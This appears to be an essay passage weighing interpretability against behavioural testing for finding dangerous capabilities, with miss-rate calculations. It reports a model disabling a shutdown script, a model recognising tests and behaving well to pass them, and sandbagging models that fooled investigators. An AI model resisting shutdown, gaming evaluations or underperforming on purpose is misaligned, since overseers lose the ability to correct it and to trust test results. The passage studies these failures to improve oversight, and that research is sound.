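In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that inspecting a model would eventually work like a brain scan, with a high chance of finding a wide range of problems. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most of them by 2027. A common argument for this optimism is that a deceptive model can tell its testers whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal computations would be much harder.

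Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument but rejected it later in 2025. Nanda agrees that a capable model could fool behavioural tests. But inspection could also easily miss something, even if the model isn't hiding anything, because of superposition and the errors in existing tools. Nanda also thinks people should rarely be very confident about any complicated property of a complicated system in unpredictable situations. On this view, neither approach is likely to make safeguards against superintelligence highly reliable, which Nanda tentatively took to mean something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Summarising a later interview, the podcast host Robert Wiblin wrote that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

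Demonstrating 99.9% sensitivity would be extremely hard, because the search would have to catch about 3,000 model organisms without a miss. A useful check on today's models can have a much lower sensitivity, and Nanda still expects inspection to be worth including among several imperfect methods. Nanda also allowed that large numbers of AI researchers might find something better, which seems more likely now than in 2025.

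Google DeepMind's team gave a more practical reason for changing course in December 2025. They had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, and judged their progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Smith and the team said they couldn't tell from the size of the error what an SAE could be used for. They learned much more from trying SAEs on specific tasks. They concluded that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that a researcher with a clear target does better to build a dataset for it.

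The team now recommends trying the simplest method first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and made clear that shutdown took priority. The model always complied after that, and the researchers didn't need to inspect its internals. To test whether a model lacks a capability, an evaluator following the same advice would start with good prompts and fine-tuning, then add inspection of the model's internals where it changes the findings.

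Lindsey gives different reasons for Anthropic's shift in December 2026. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As this continues, testers who rely on reading what a model writes will miss more, so even an incomplete view of its internals becomes more valuable. Anthropic also needs to inspect its models' internals to work out why they have misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems. It already runs monitors based on interpretability tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

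Some researchers are more hopeful that a full account is possible. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, listing all of a model's parts will be much easier than it looked. An inspector would still have to work out whether individually harmless parts add up to a dangerous skill.

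*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a developer needs to understand a model before deploying it, and compares AI to surgery. Hospitals don't need a theory of how surgeons' brains work before letting them operate, because there are exams, supervised practice, records of results and ways to withdraw a licence. That seems a good approach for deciding whether an AI system can be trusted to read scans. It is less helpful for showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because an exam is designed to show that somebody can do something, and a model, unlike a surgeon, might have a reason to fail.

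### Whether the errors differ

The best argument for using an imperfect inspection tool is that it may catch cases that behavioural tests miss. Suppose a behavioural test and an inspection each miss 20% of dangerous capabilities. If their misses are independent, they jointly miss 4%, and two clean results reduce a 30% prior to about 1.7%. If they fail on exactly the same cases, they jointly miss 20%, and the inspection adds nothing to the 8% that the behavioural test left. In between, the joint miss rate is

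$$0.04 + 0.16\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 12% and leaves about a 5% chance that the capability is present. The second search also has a cost. If each method wrongly flags 20% of clean models, independently of the other, 36% of clean models will set off at least one alarm.

Some evidence suggests that the errors do differ. On Anthropic's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Lindsey's team found a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test, subtracted it and ran the tests again. The rate was then about 8%, according to Smith and the Google DeepMind team. Changing a model's activations can cause bad behaviour as well as reveal it, and a comparison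 with random directions helps evaluators tell which has happened. Even so, the ordinary tests gave false reassurance in this case, and access to the model's internals helped correct it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used natural language autoencoders to find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. In the sandbagging game, probes gave high deception scores to a model that investigators had wrongly cleared after prompting it, though the probes failed on the other sandbagger. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study in which researchers detected hazard information inside a model much more reliably than the model acted on it, with a gap of 53 percentage points. Judged by its behaviour alone, such a model would seem to have missed the hazard, even though a probe would detect the information inside it.

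Most of this evidence concerns whether a model recognises a test or is hiding something. That is relevant to sandbagging, but it doesn't show that inspection would find a dangerous skill that testers had overlooked. The clinical result comes closer to showing this, but it involves information that the model fails to act on, which is not yet a capability.

The clearest evidence about missed knowledge comes from models that RMU, an unlearning method, had supposedly made to forget dangerous biology. Inspection and behavioural testing both missed the knowledge that remained, and only further training revealed it.

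The two methods can also share mistakes for ordinary reasons. If nobody thinks of a text that calls on the skill, a probe and a behavioural test will both miss it. The same evaluators often choose the tasks for both, based on the same idea of what an attacker would do. Using different people and different tasks for the inspection might reduce these shared mistakes with less effort than building a better probe.

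Evaluators can measure how much the two methods' misses overlap by trying each method on the model organisms that the other missed. If a behavioural test misses 20 cases out of 100, and inspection catches 16 of those 20, the joint miss rate is 4%, as it would be if the misses were independent. But 20 cases is a small sample, so the 95% range for the joint miss rate is about 1% to 9%, and the difference between planted and natural capabilities adds further uncertainty. If the joint miss rate were 9%, two clean results would still leave a chance of nearly 4% that the model has the capability.
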